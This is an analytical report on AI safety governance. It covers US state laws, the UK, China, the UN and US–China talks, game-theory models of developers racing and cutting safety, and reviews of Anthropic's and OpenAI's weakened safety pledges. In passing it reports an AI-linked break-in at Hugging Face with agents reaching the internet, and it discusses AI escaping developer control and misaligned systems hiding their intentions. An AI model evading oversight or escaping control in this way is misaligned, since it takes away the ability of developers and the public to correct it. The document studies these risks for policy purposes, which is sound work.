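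Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

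Huxiu's analysis finds that these laws have begun to cover work before release. California counts the computing used to retrain a model towards the threshold at which its rules apply, and Illinois's new AI safety law refers to development as well as deployment. But the main disclosure duties still begin with deployment. States oversee internal work indirectly, through risk assessments of how a company uses its own models and yearly outside audits.

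An audit or incident report would have been useful in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet more than a month before the attack, and a legal duty to report this might have brought it to someone who understood it. However, none of these laws creates a regulator that must approve dangerous training runs before they start, and Trump has signed executive orders meant to limit state regulation of AI.

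### The United Kingdom and China

Britain acknowledged the risk early. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, it persuaded the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and be hard to control. It also founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities and behavior.

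Britain is better at investigating the danger than at acting on its findings. The institute depends on developers' cooperation. It can publish an alarming result, but it can't demand access to a model or block its release. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Two years after Labour won, the government had still not put such a bill before Parliament.

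In China, rules in force since 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, and regulators can order a service to stop. However, the assessments give a lot of weight to political content. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, which is much the same gap as in Europe. Official Chinese guidance lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it isn't binding.

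China could probably do more than its laws provide for, because the Communist Party can put pressure on a company without a court order or a statute. According to an observer quoted by thezvi, one US senator argued at a recent hearing that China would never let AI systems operate out of control and would stop when it met the same problems. That is a guess about the party's motives, and China publishes too little about its internal testing for outsiders to check it.

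### The UN and the US–China talks

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. This account comes from Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter AI rules.

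The briefing brought the subject to the Security Council, the only UN body that can bind every member state. The briefing itself created no obligations, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Direct talks between the United States and China have produced slightly more. In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

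A warning channel between the U.S. and China could be valuable if an escaped AI system attacked computers in both countries, because each government might otherwise suspect the other. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements in mid-November did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It was also unclear which incidents would count as serious enough for an alert. If the threshold is high enough to exclude the Hugging Face break-in, the channel might not be used until it was too late to help.

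Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Joe Biden and Xi put a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in writing in 2024. Even a written version of the Trump-Xi agreement would cover how armies use AI, whereas the worry about superintelligence is mainly that a system stops following its users' orders.

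### What an international agreement would involve

Campaigners want governments to go much further. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (*Time*, 2026), Miotti argues for a ban now rather than waiting for "another warning shot". Aguirre asks every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work (above all on AI that improves itself), and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

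For a country without a leading developer, exclusion from the market is the most practical of Aguirre's demands. A large economy could require inspections as a condition of sale without waiting for a treaty. The licensing demand would in practice ban superintelligence, because companies would have to guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop it, and nobody can guarantee that for a superintelligence.

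Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement to enforce a ban worldwide. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council, and other countries would join under a mixture of benefits and sanctions. The limits depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 calculations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
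| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. People could still use existing models.

Scher and colleagues think governments could verify this because advanced AI chips are expensive, come from few suppliers, and are needed by the thousand. Inspectors would find the existing chips and track new ones. Anyone whose chips exceed the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

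Limits on computing would not be enough, since developers keep finding algorithms that achieve more with the same amount of computing. If better algorithms tripled what each calculation achieves every year, then after three years a permitted run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

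The restrictions on research are the weakest part of Scher and colleagues' plan. Research is harder to detect than a data centre, which uses a noticeable amount of electricity, because a good idea can be stored on a laptop. Governments would also have to decide which research is dangerous, and an authoritarian government could use that power for other purposes. Scher and colleagues concede a risk of this kind but think the present course is worse. Their argument is strong if extinction is as likely as they believe. If the risk is 1%, a large monitoring regime that might last for decades is much harder to justify.

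### The case for waiting

The Trump administration gives several reasons for restraint in regulating AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. He does not want to destroy its potential. Bessent adds that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, some of which people already use in cyberattacks.

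The benefits are a serious consideration, since more people die when a technology that prevents disease is delayed. Early rules can also cover the wrong things, so a government that waits might write a better law. European legislators wrote the AI Act around finished products, and two years later the most alarming incident involved an unfinished one.

However, waiting is only worthwhile if the government learns something in the meantime. A government that cannot inspect models or require incident reports depends on what companies choose to disclose, and the AI Office found those disclosures inadequate. The case for patience therefore supports postponing bans and licences while making inspection and reporting compulsory immediately. The administration has asked for voluntary inspection and reporting but has not explained why patience requires them to stay voluntary.

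A stronger objection to a halt is that China could take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A year-long American pause would then end with a Chinese company ahead, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Even if both countries stopped, developers elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years, so the draft agreement covers the whole world.

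This is a weak reason to avoid inspection. If compulsory testing delayed each new American model by a month, a six-month lead would shrink to five months, but it would not keep shrinking, because the delays would not add up. The administration also tried to widen the lead on 16 November by tightening limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. If he is right, the United States can be more cautious than his argument about the race suggests.

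Xi's stated position also makes cooperation look less hopeless. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The statement commits him to little, and a country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. The best way to find out whether Xi means it would be to offer a limited agreement that both sides can verify.

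### Public goods and uncertain evidence

Free-riding explains part of the weak government response, especially in countries without a leading AI developer, because every country benefits from a lower risk whether or not it helps pay to reduce it. It explains less about the United States, which could gain enough from its own safety to pay for it alone, as Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest. The United States could also inspect developers at home without other countries' agreement, since that mainly requires a domestic law.

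Uncertain evidence better explains why governments hesitate over expensive measures. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of the AI Act, has suggested that companies' warnings about extinction may be partly marketing, and she thinks the present risks are mostly in cybersecurity. But she added that a company should not put a system on the market if it believes the system is very dangerous. Her office has acted on the evidence of hacking without first deciding whether superintelligence could end humanity, and other governments could do the same.

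### Short electoral horizons

Politicians have a reason to neglect dangers that will arrive after they leave office. Voters notice the burdens of a safety law now, but they can't see a catastrophe it prevented, so they have little reason to reward the politicians who passed it. On this account, governments will neglect the risks of superintelligence for the same reason they put off repairing bridges.

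Recent polling only partly fits this. In autumn 2026, according to thezvi, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after the pollster reminded them of competition with China. Another national poll found that nearly 80% of Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development.

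The 64% figure does not mean that most voters expect extinction, because a person can think it somewhat likely that AI *could* be a threat and still consider a catastrophe improbable. But voters are clearly not asking politicians to leave the industry alone.

Voters agree about AI more than they care about it. AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, roughly level with crime, although Shor found that its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. A politician can safely disappoint voters on an issue that few of them vote on. AI is unlikely to have decided many races in the November Senate elections, since it had ranked 22nd a few weeks earlier, although the Future of Life Institute responded to the results with the headline "The pro-human movement is winning".

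Low salience (how much an issue matters to people when they vote) explains inaction better than short terms of office do. Recent forecasts weaken the argument that short terms are to blame. Jack Clark of Anthropic now thinks AI could become capable of fully improving itself in 2027, and Geoffrey Hinton says Congress has "maybe a year" to act. Politicians who believed these forecasts would expect the danger within a single two-year House term. Those who do nothing probably doubt the forecasts or expect no punishment for ignoring them.

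### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2025, industry money seemed like a sufficient explanation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), launched with more than $100 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Many people expected it to scare politicians away from regulation.

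By October 2026 the other side seemed to be spending more.

| | Leading the Future and affiliates | Groups and donors favouring AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Spending this election cycle | $28.4 million | $48 million |
| Recent fundraising | No new donations to the main PAC last quarter | $11.7 million raised by one group, Guardrails Alliance |
| Notable setback or advantage | Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million | Support from AI company employees |

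The figures for Leading the Future's spending come from Hashim and Irwin. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports the analysis that produced the $48 million figure. The totals aren't fully comparable, because the larger includes individual donors while the smaller covers one network. Leading the Future also had over $20 million left. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that industry money had silenced everyone else.

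Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and he lost his congressional primary. But the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 supporting Moran, who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim, who has long criticised the group, concludes that voters' desire for regulation was too strong for the group to overcome.

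That may be too optimistic. Politicians could have kept quiet because they feared being the next Bores, and a list of votes would not show it. Donors told Curi that they began giving because they worried that industry spending would silence candidates. Companies also have influence beyond campaign money. They employ lobbyists, advise officials, and in this case met with the White House to set the dates for their own obligations. Some developers publicly ask for regulation, which makes it harder to generalize about what the industry wants.

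Lobbying probably affects what a law contains more than it affects whether the public wants one. For example, the administration responded to the summer's incidents with an accord that adopts several of the safeguards critics had asked for but leaves enforcement to the companies.

### Attention and binding action

Governments have now noticed the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to struggle to get meetings with lawmakers. When he visited one representative in September, at least six others came in to ask questions such as how much time was left. Soon afterwards, senators from both parties questioned experts on "rogue AI" at a hearing, and an observer quoted by thezvi thought that most of them understood misalignment well. The observer was an enthusiast describing one hearing, but the subject has also reached the Security Council and three meetings between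 Trump and Xi, so more speeches about it would add little.

Binding action is much scarcer, and part of the shortfall is hard to defend at almost any plausible level of risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a budget of roughly $1 billion a year, so an AI inspectorate of the same size would cost about $10 billion over a decade. At the value regulators place on a life, it would pay for itself in the United States alone if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0003 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that is about one part in 3,400 of it. Companies would also bear costs, and delays would matter, but even if the total cost were ten times higher, the inspectorate would need to remove less than 1% of the risk.

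A similar calculation doesn't support a worldwide ban as easily, because a ban's downsides are far larger and its success depends on rivals who don't trust each other. Governments can reasonably disagree about a ban. It is much harder to justify leaving inspectors without a clear right to examine models inside a laboratory, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

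## Modelling how competition affects effort on safety

The first company to build a very capable AI system keeps most of the profit if the system works, but bears only a small part of the loss if the system harms everyone. Economists call the part that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could take a safety measure that lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $1 billion to the company's shareholders, because it protects 0.1% of the company's value. If each life is valued at $10 million, it is worth $3.4 trillion to the American public. If the measure cost $2 billion, a company that cared only about its own value would not pay for it.

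This shortfall would exist even if only one company were building such systems. Competition adds another reason to skimp on safety, because a company that spends longer on it may lose the profit altogether.

### A two-company example

Imagine two evenly matched companies trying to build the same system. The first to finish earns $100 billion and the other earns nothing. A careful winner has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys both companies, and a winner that cut its safety work has a 10% chance. If only one company cuts, it finishes first 80% of the time. Expected profits, in billions of dollars, are then:

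| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 49.5, B 49.5 | A 19.8, B 72 |
| A cuts safety | A 72, B 19.8 | A 45, B 45 |

When both companies are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 99% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so each expects 0.5 × 0.99 × $100 billion = $49.5 billion. If A alone cuts safety, its chance of winning rises to 80% and its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins falls to 90%, so it expects 0.8 × 0.9 × $100 billion = $72 billion. If B cuts safety, A expects $45 billion by cutting too and $19.8 billion by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut. Each then expects $4.5 billion less than if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 10%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company with no rival would be careful, because it would expect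 $99 billion that way and $90 billion if it cut safety.

A company would choose caution if it bore even a tiny share of the public's loss from a disaster. Suppose each company counted a disaster as an extra loss to itself, on top of the lost profit. If that loss were more than about $313 billion, a company would choose caution when its rival did too. If the rival cut safety, the loss would have to exceed $1.4 trillion, because the rival would probably win anyway and one company's caution would lower the risk only from 10% to 8.2%. Even $1.4 trillion is just 0.04% of the value of all American lives at the regulators' figure, but few companies could pay that much.

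### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known formal model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has *n* teams and works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
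- The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is hostility. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is ε × se/µ. The cost is that the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the two are equal:

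s = µ / (e × n), so the chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. For two teams with maximum hostility and µ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half and a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would bring that to 80%. The formulas for the other cases give these results, all with µ = 1:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
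|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. But adding teams can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and hostility of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

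Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely in the model. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and its safety level equals its lead divided by hostility. At maximum hostility, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Because benchmark scores are public, today's developers are probably closer to this case than to one where teams know nothing about capabilities. The result concerns only information about capability, so it gives no reason to keep safety practices secret. Companies that could check each other's precautions might reach agreements that the model leaves out.

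The percentages are not forecasts. A hostility of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a worldwide disaster, and presumably few executives think that of a competitor. At a hostility of 0.1, two teams have a 10% chance of disaster if they know everything about each other, but still a 39% chance if they know only their own capability. The weakest teams take almost no precautions, and stronger ones cut theirs just enough to stay ahead. So a race can be dangerous even when most participants hardly care who wins.

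### When the assumptions fail

Both examples assume that safety slows a developer down. In the two-company example, cutting safety raises the chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 80%. If it raised the chance only to 54%, a company would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did.

Some safety work also makes a product more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The technique made models better at following instructions, which safety researchers wanted and customers would pay for. Competition encourages this kind of work much more than it encourages checking whether a model would misbehave in rare circumstances that customers never see, yet that is the checking that matters most for a system able to hide its intentions.

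The winner may not take everything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, lists several advantages of arriving late. A follower can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. If coming second in the two-company example were worth $80 billion, a company facing a careful rival would expect $89.1 billion from being careful and $87.8 billion from cutting safety effort. Caution would then be stable, but only if each company thought its rival at least about 74% likely to be careful.

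Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. It offers far more hope than a prisoner's dilemma, because a credible promise to be careful can be enough to secure cooperation.

The remaining assumption, that a disaster strikes everyone, can understate or overstate developers' reasons to prevent one. If a failure ruins only the company responsible and harms its customers, the survivors can sue, buy from someone else and learn from the accident. But if a failure harms outsiders and leaves the industry untouched, developers have even less reason to prevent it than in the model, where a disaster threatens them too.

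### Liability, reputation and customers

Many industries reward speed without a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they spend years on trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made selling unsafe drugs expensive. They argue that the same forces apply to AI but appear to be weaker.

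Customers will pay more for a safe product only if they can tell that it is safe. An airline passenger can't inspect the software that helps fly the plane, and an AI system is even harder to judge, since its own developers understand little of what happens inside it. Customers could wait for accidents and avoid the companies that have them, but that doesn't help if the first serious accident is irreversible. A developer may also overestimate the safety of its own product, and so underinvest in safety even if it would gladly pay for every precaution it thought necessary.

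A company's concern for its reputation protects customers better than it protects bystanders. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 because of a possible brake fault, the danger was partly to pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in which car anyone bought. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe could be bystanders in this sense, and those in future generations could not punish the company at all.

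That leaves liability, which can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product, but a company can't pay more than it has. If it is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders lose the same amount in a disaster costing $2 trillion as in one costing $2,000 trillion, and a court cannot collect anything after human extinction. A fine for cutting safety can work better because regulators can impose it before a disaster happens. In the two-company example, the fine would have to exceed $25.2 billion to make caution the better choice in every case. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in revenue. To work here, a deterrent has to be large compared with the prize for winning, even if the missing safety work would have cost little.

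Askell and colleagues admit that their analysis is deliberately pessimistic. Companies consist of people who mostly don't want to hurt anyone, and employees can refuse to work on something they think is reckless. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling, because a manager who is sure that every rival will cheat has a reason to cheat first.

Two developers could agree to run the same safety tests before each release and still compete on price and quality. Such an agreement is easier to keep if each side has little to gain by breaking it and little to lose if the other side does. In the two-company example, neither condition holds, because a company gains $22.5 billion by cheating on a careful rival and loses $29.7 billion if the rival cheats.

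### Racing between states

National governments have a similar problem, but they compete for military power as well as profit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The case for racing requires that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over every other country, that it matters a great deal who gets that advantage, and that another country is already racing or likely to start.

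If all that is true, racing looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in stages. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
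| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the second row include losing control of AI, war and misuse. A race also leaves less time to study each generation of systems before the next arrives, and it makes safety tests less useful, because a country that won't slow down can't act on a bad result. Despite these dangers, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since its payoff is 4 rather than 3 in one case and 1 rather than 0 in the other.

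The later rows do change it. A decisive advantage might require a lead of many generations of AI, which would be hard to keep. On a five-level scale of computer security, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would reliably keep out the most capable governments. A rival could therefore steal a model it could not build. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Once cooperation brings its own benefits, such as shared safety research and inspections that reassure both sides, the game becomes a stag hunt.

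That last step depends on agreements that both sides can verify, and the table assumes that these benefits are available. Even if they are, a country certain that its rival will race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to judge that case because they think that no country is certain to race and that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They also set aside the possibility that extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. If a government valued a two-sided race below zero for that reason, it should stay out whatever its rival did, given the numbers in the last row.

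Beliefs about the danger matter as much as the true danger. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, models two countries and finds that both speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. It also finds that cooperation is more stable when they perceive more risk. In the model, both countries have the same beliefs. In practice, one government may think the risk is 10% while the other thinks it is 0.1%, and the less worried one has little reason to hold back.

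Rendall and colleagues describe three risks in a race between the United States and China. Either country could lose the race, the rivalry could lead to war, or both could lose control of what they build. War could start before anyone builds a superintelligence, for example if one side feared the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could already come into conflict.

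They also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". As evidence, they point to the lack of the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, and to American decisions to allow some exports of advanced chips to China. The evidence from chip exports is weaker now, because the United States tightened its limits in November 2026. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers don't independently support each other.

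Their most practical suggestion is for rival countries to share methods of keeping AI under control, which doesn't need a treaty. Each has a reason to share because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. However, a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an enemy's army.

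*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. This could reduce the fear of coming second, which is one reason to race, but it would do less about a misaligned system built in the United States.

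### Whether a cautious leader should stay ahead

The usual argument against stopping is that it would only hand the lead to someone worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this view of the race, sums up the argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". In an influential 2024 version, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, but a country with a rival just behind it could not.

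The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him. When capabilities are public, a leader's safety rises with its lead. At maximum hostility, a leader that is 0.6 ahead takes three times as much care as one that is 0.2 ahead. However, the model starts with the lead already in place, so it doesn't cover the risks a country or company would have to take to build that lead.

Whether a cautious AI developer reduces the risk of catastrophe by staying in the race depends partly on how its rival would behave if it withdrew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cautious developer is ahead and has an 80% chance of staying there. Its system would have a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if it used its lead to work on safety and a 10% chance if it didn't, while its reckless rival's system would have a 20% chance. If the leader stays in the race and uses its lead for safety, the overall risk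 is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If it stays but never slows down to do that work, the risk is 12%. Both are lower than the 20% risk if it withdraws and the rival stays as reckless. But the rival may be reckless partly because it is trying to catch up. If the rival's risk fell to 7% once the leader withdrew, withdrawing would be safer.

So the argument holds if the rival would continue about as fast and as carelessly whatever the leader did. The leader also needs a lead long enough for safety work to make a difference, and must be willing to use it up. It must prevent the rival from stealing or copying its advances, because otherwise its own progress speeds the rival up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would meet these conditions. They see little sign that the Trump administration would put alignment ahead of AI dominance, and note that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China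 would not attack first.

Scher and colleagues think the best American developers are roughly six months ahead of the nearest Chinese company. That lead would allow for more testing but probably not for solving a hard research problem. American companies also have domestic rivals that are much less than six months behind. Each company can argue that it is the responsible one, but at most a few can be right, so anyone who makes this argument should be able to say in advance what finding would make them slow down, and by how much.

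### Signs of a damaging race

The models imply that a developer's effort on safety changes with the position of its rivals. Fast releases and large investments are not enough to show that competition is harming safety, because a healthy market has them too. A small safety budget is not enough either, since a monopolist might also spend too little.

| Event | Ordinary competition | Damaging race |
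|---|---|---|
| A rival is about to release a similar model | Safety tests go ahead as planned | The developer shortens or skips tests |
| A developer gains a longer lead | Its safety practices stay the same | It takes more time over safety |
| One developer delays a release for safety | Rivals keep their schedules or adopt the same check | Rivals speed up to take its customers |
| A model has a serious safety failure | Customers and investors leave | Sales and funding hardly change |
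| A government proposes equal rules for all | Developers resist the expense | Developers that won't slow down alone ask for the rules |

Each of these signs has other possible explanations. Testing can get shorter because software now does it faster, and a large company may ask for rules because they would burden its smaller competitors. The most convincing evidence would be internal records showing that staff considered a test necessary and managers dropped it because of a competitor's release date. If the missing tests returned after a rival fell behind, that would also suggest that competition was probably the cause.

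Signs of a race between countries would include governments taking over or heavily funding the most advanced projects, researchers no longer moving between rival countries, and companies no longer publishing models that foreigners can download. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little of this in 2025. More export controls alone would be ambiguous evidence, because a country might impose them to slow a rival without speeding up its own work. If the government also exempted its own developers from safety tests and cited the rival as the reason, that would be much better evidence of a race.

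## Checking whether developers have cut corners

To check an accusation that a developer cut corners, an outsider needs evidence that it dropped, weakened or skipped a safeguard it had promised, and that it did so because of competition. A developer that never promised the safeguard may have been careless, but it did not break its word. Evidence of the motive matters because a developer may also drop a safeguard it has decided is useless.

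A case counts here as shown if the change is public and the company gave competition as a reason in its own statements or records. It is plausible if the facts fit both competition and another explanation, and unshown if nothing public connects the change to competition.

A developer that promises little can do well on this test without being careful. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had few promises to break, because they had not published a full safety framework, meaning rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

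### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that promise from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic does not have to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

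Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The company's own account therefore establishes this case.

It is less clear that the change has made anyone less safe so far. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had reached a point where the old policy would have forced it to stop. But a pledge to pause can influence a company before a pause is required, because managers who know they may have to pause have a reason to finish safeguards early.

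Under the new condition, Anthropic also doesn't have to pause when a rival is close behind, which is when race models predict that developers will take the least care. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of a few months isn't significant, the condition for a pause may almost never be met.

Anthropic could reply that openly withdrawing a promise is better than keeping one it would break under pressure. The risk reports that replaced the pledge also have some value. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's critique of Amodei's essay, praises the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI for often revealing embarrassing or alarming things. However, a company can publish an alarming report and continue training.

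Amodei has since made a good argument against relying on such promises. In explaining why the White House accord needs a law behind it, he said that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His own company, Anthropic, had gone back on such a commitment nine months earlier.

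### Clauses about what rivals do

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release would make the world more dangerous and limit how much its own safeguards could help. It promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 included a similar clause, on the grounds that its own model would add little to the risk.

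That reasoning applies better to misuse than to misalignment. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk. But a second misaligned system could cause a catastrophe of its own. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI's has a 1% chance with full safeguards and a 10% chance without them. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10.9% if OpenAI keeps its safeguards and 19% if it drops them.

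These clauses also let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards. If one company releases a dangerous model, every competitor with such a clause is allowed to relax its own standards, even if none would have done so first. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but OpenAI could keep that promise by being only slightly more careful than a reckless company.

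The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Competition therefore weakened the promises, but no one has shown that any developer has used such a condition to release a model with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced doing so.

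### Shorter tests and late reports

In July 2023 OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The following spring, OpenAI gave its safety staff about a week to test GPT-4o. Employees later told the *Washington Post* that they had felt pressure to finish in time, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives wanted to release GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before the conference began.

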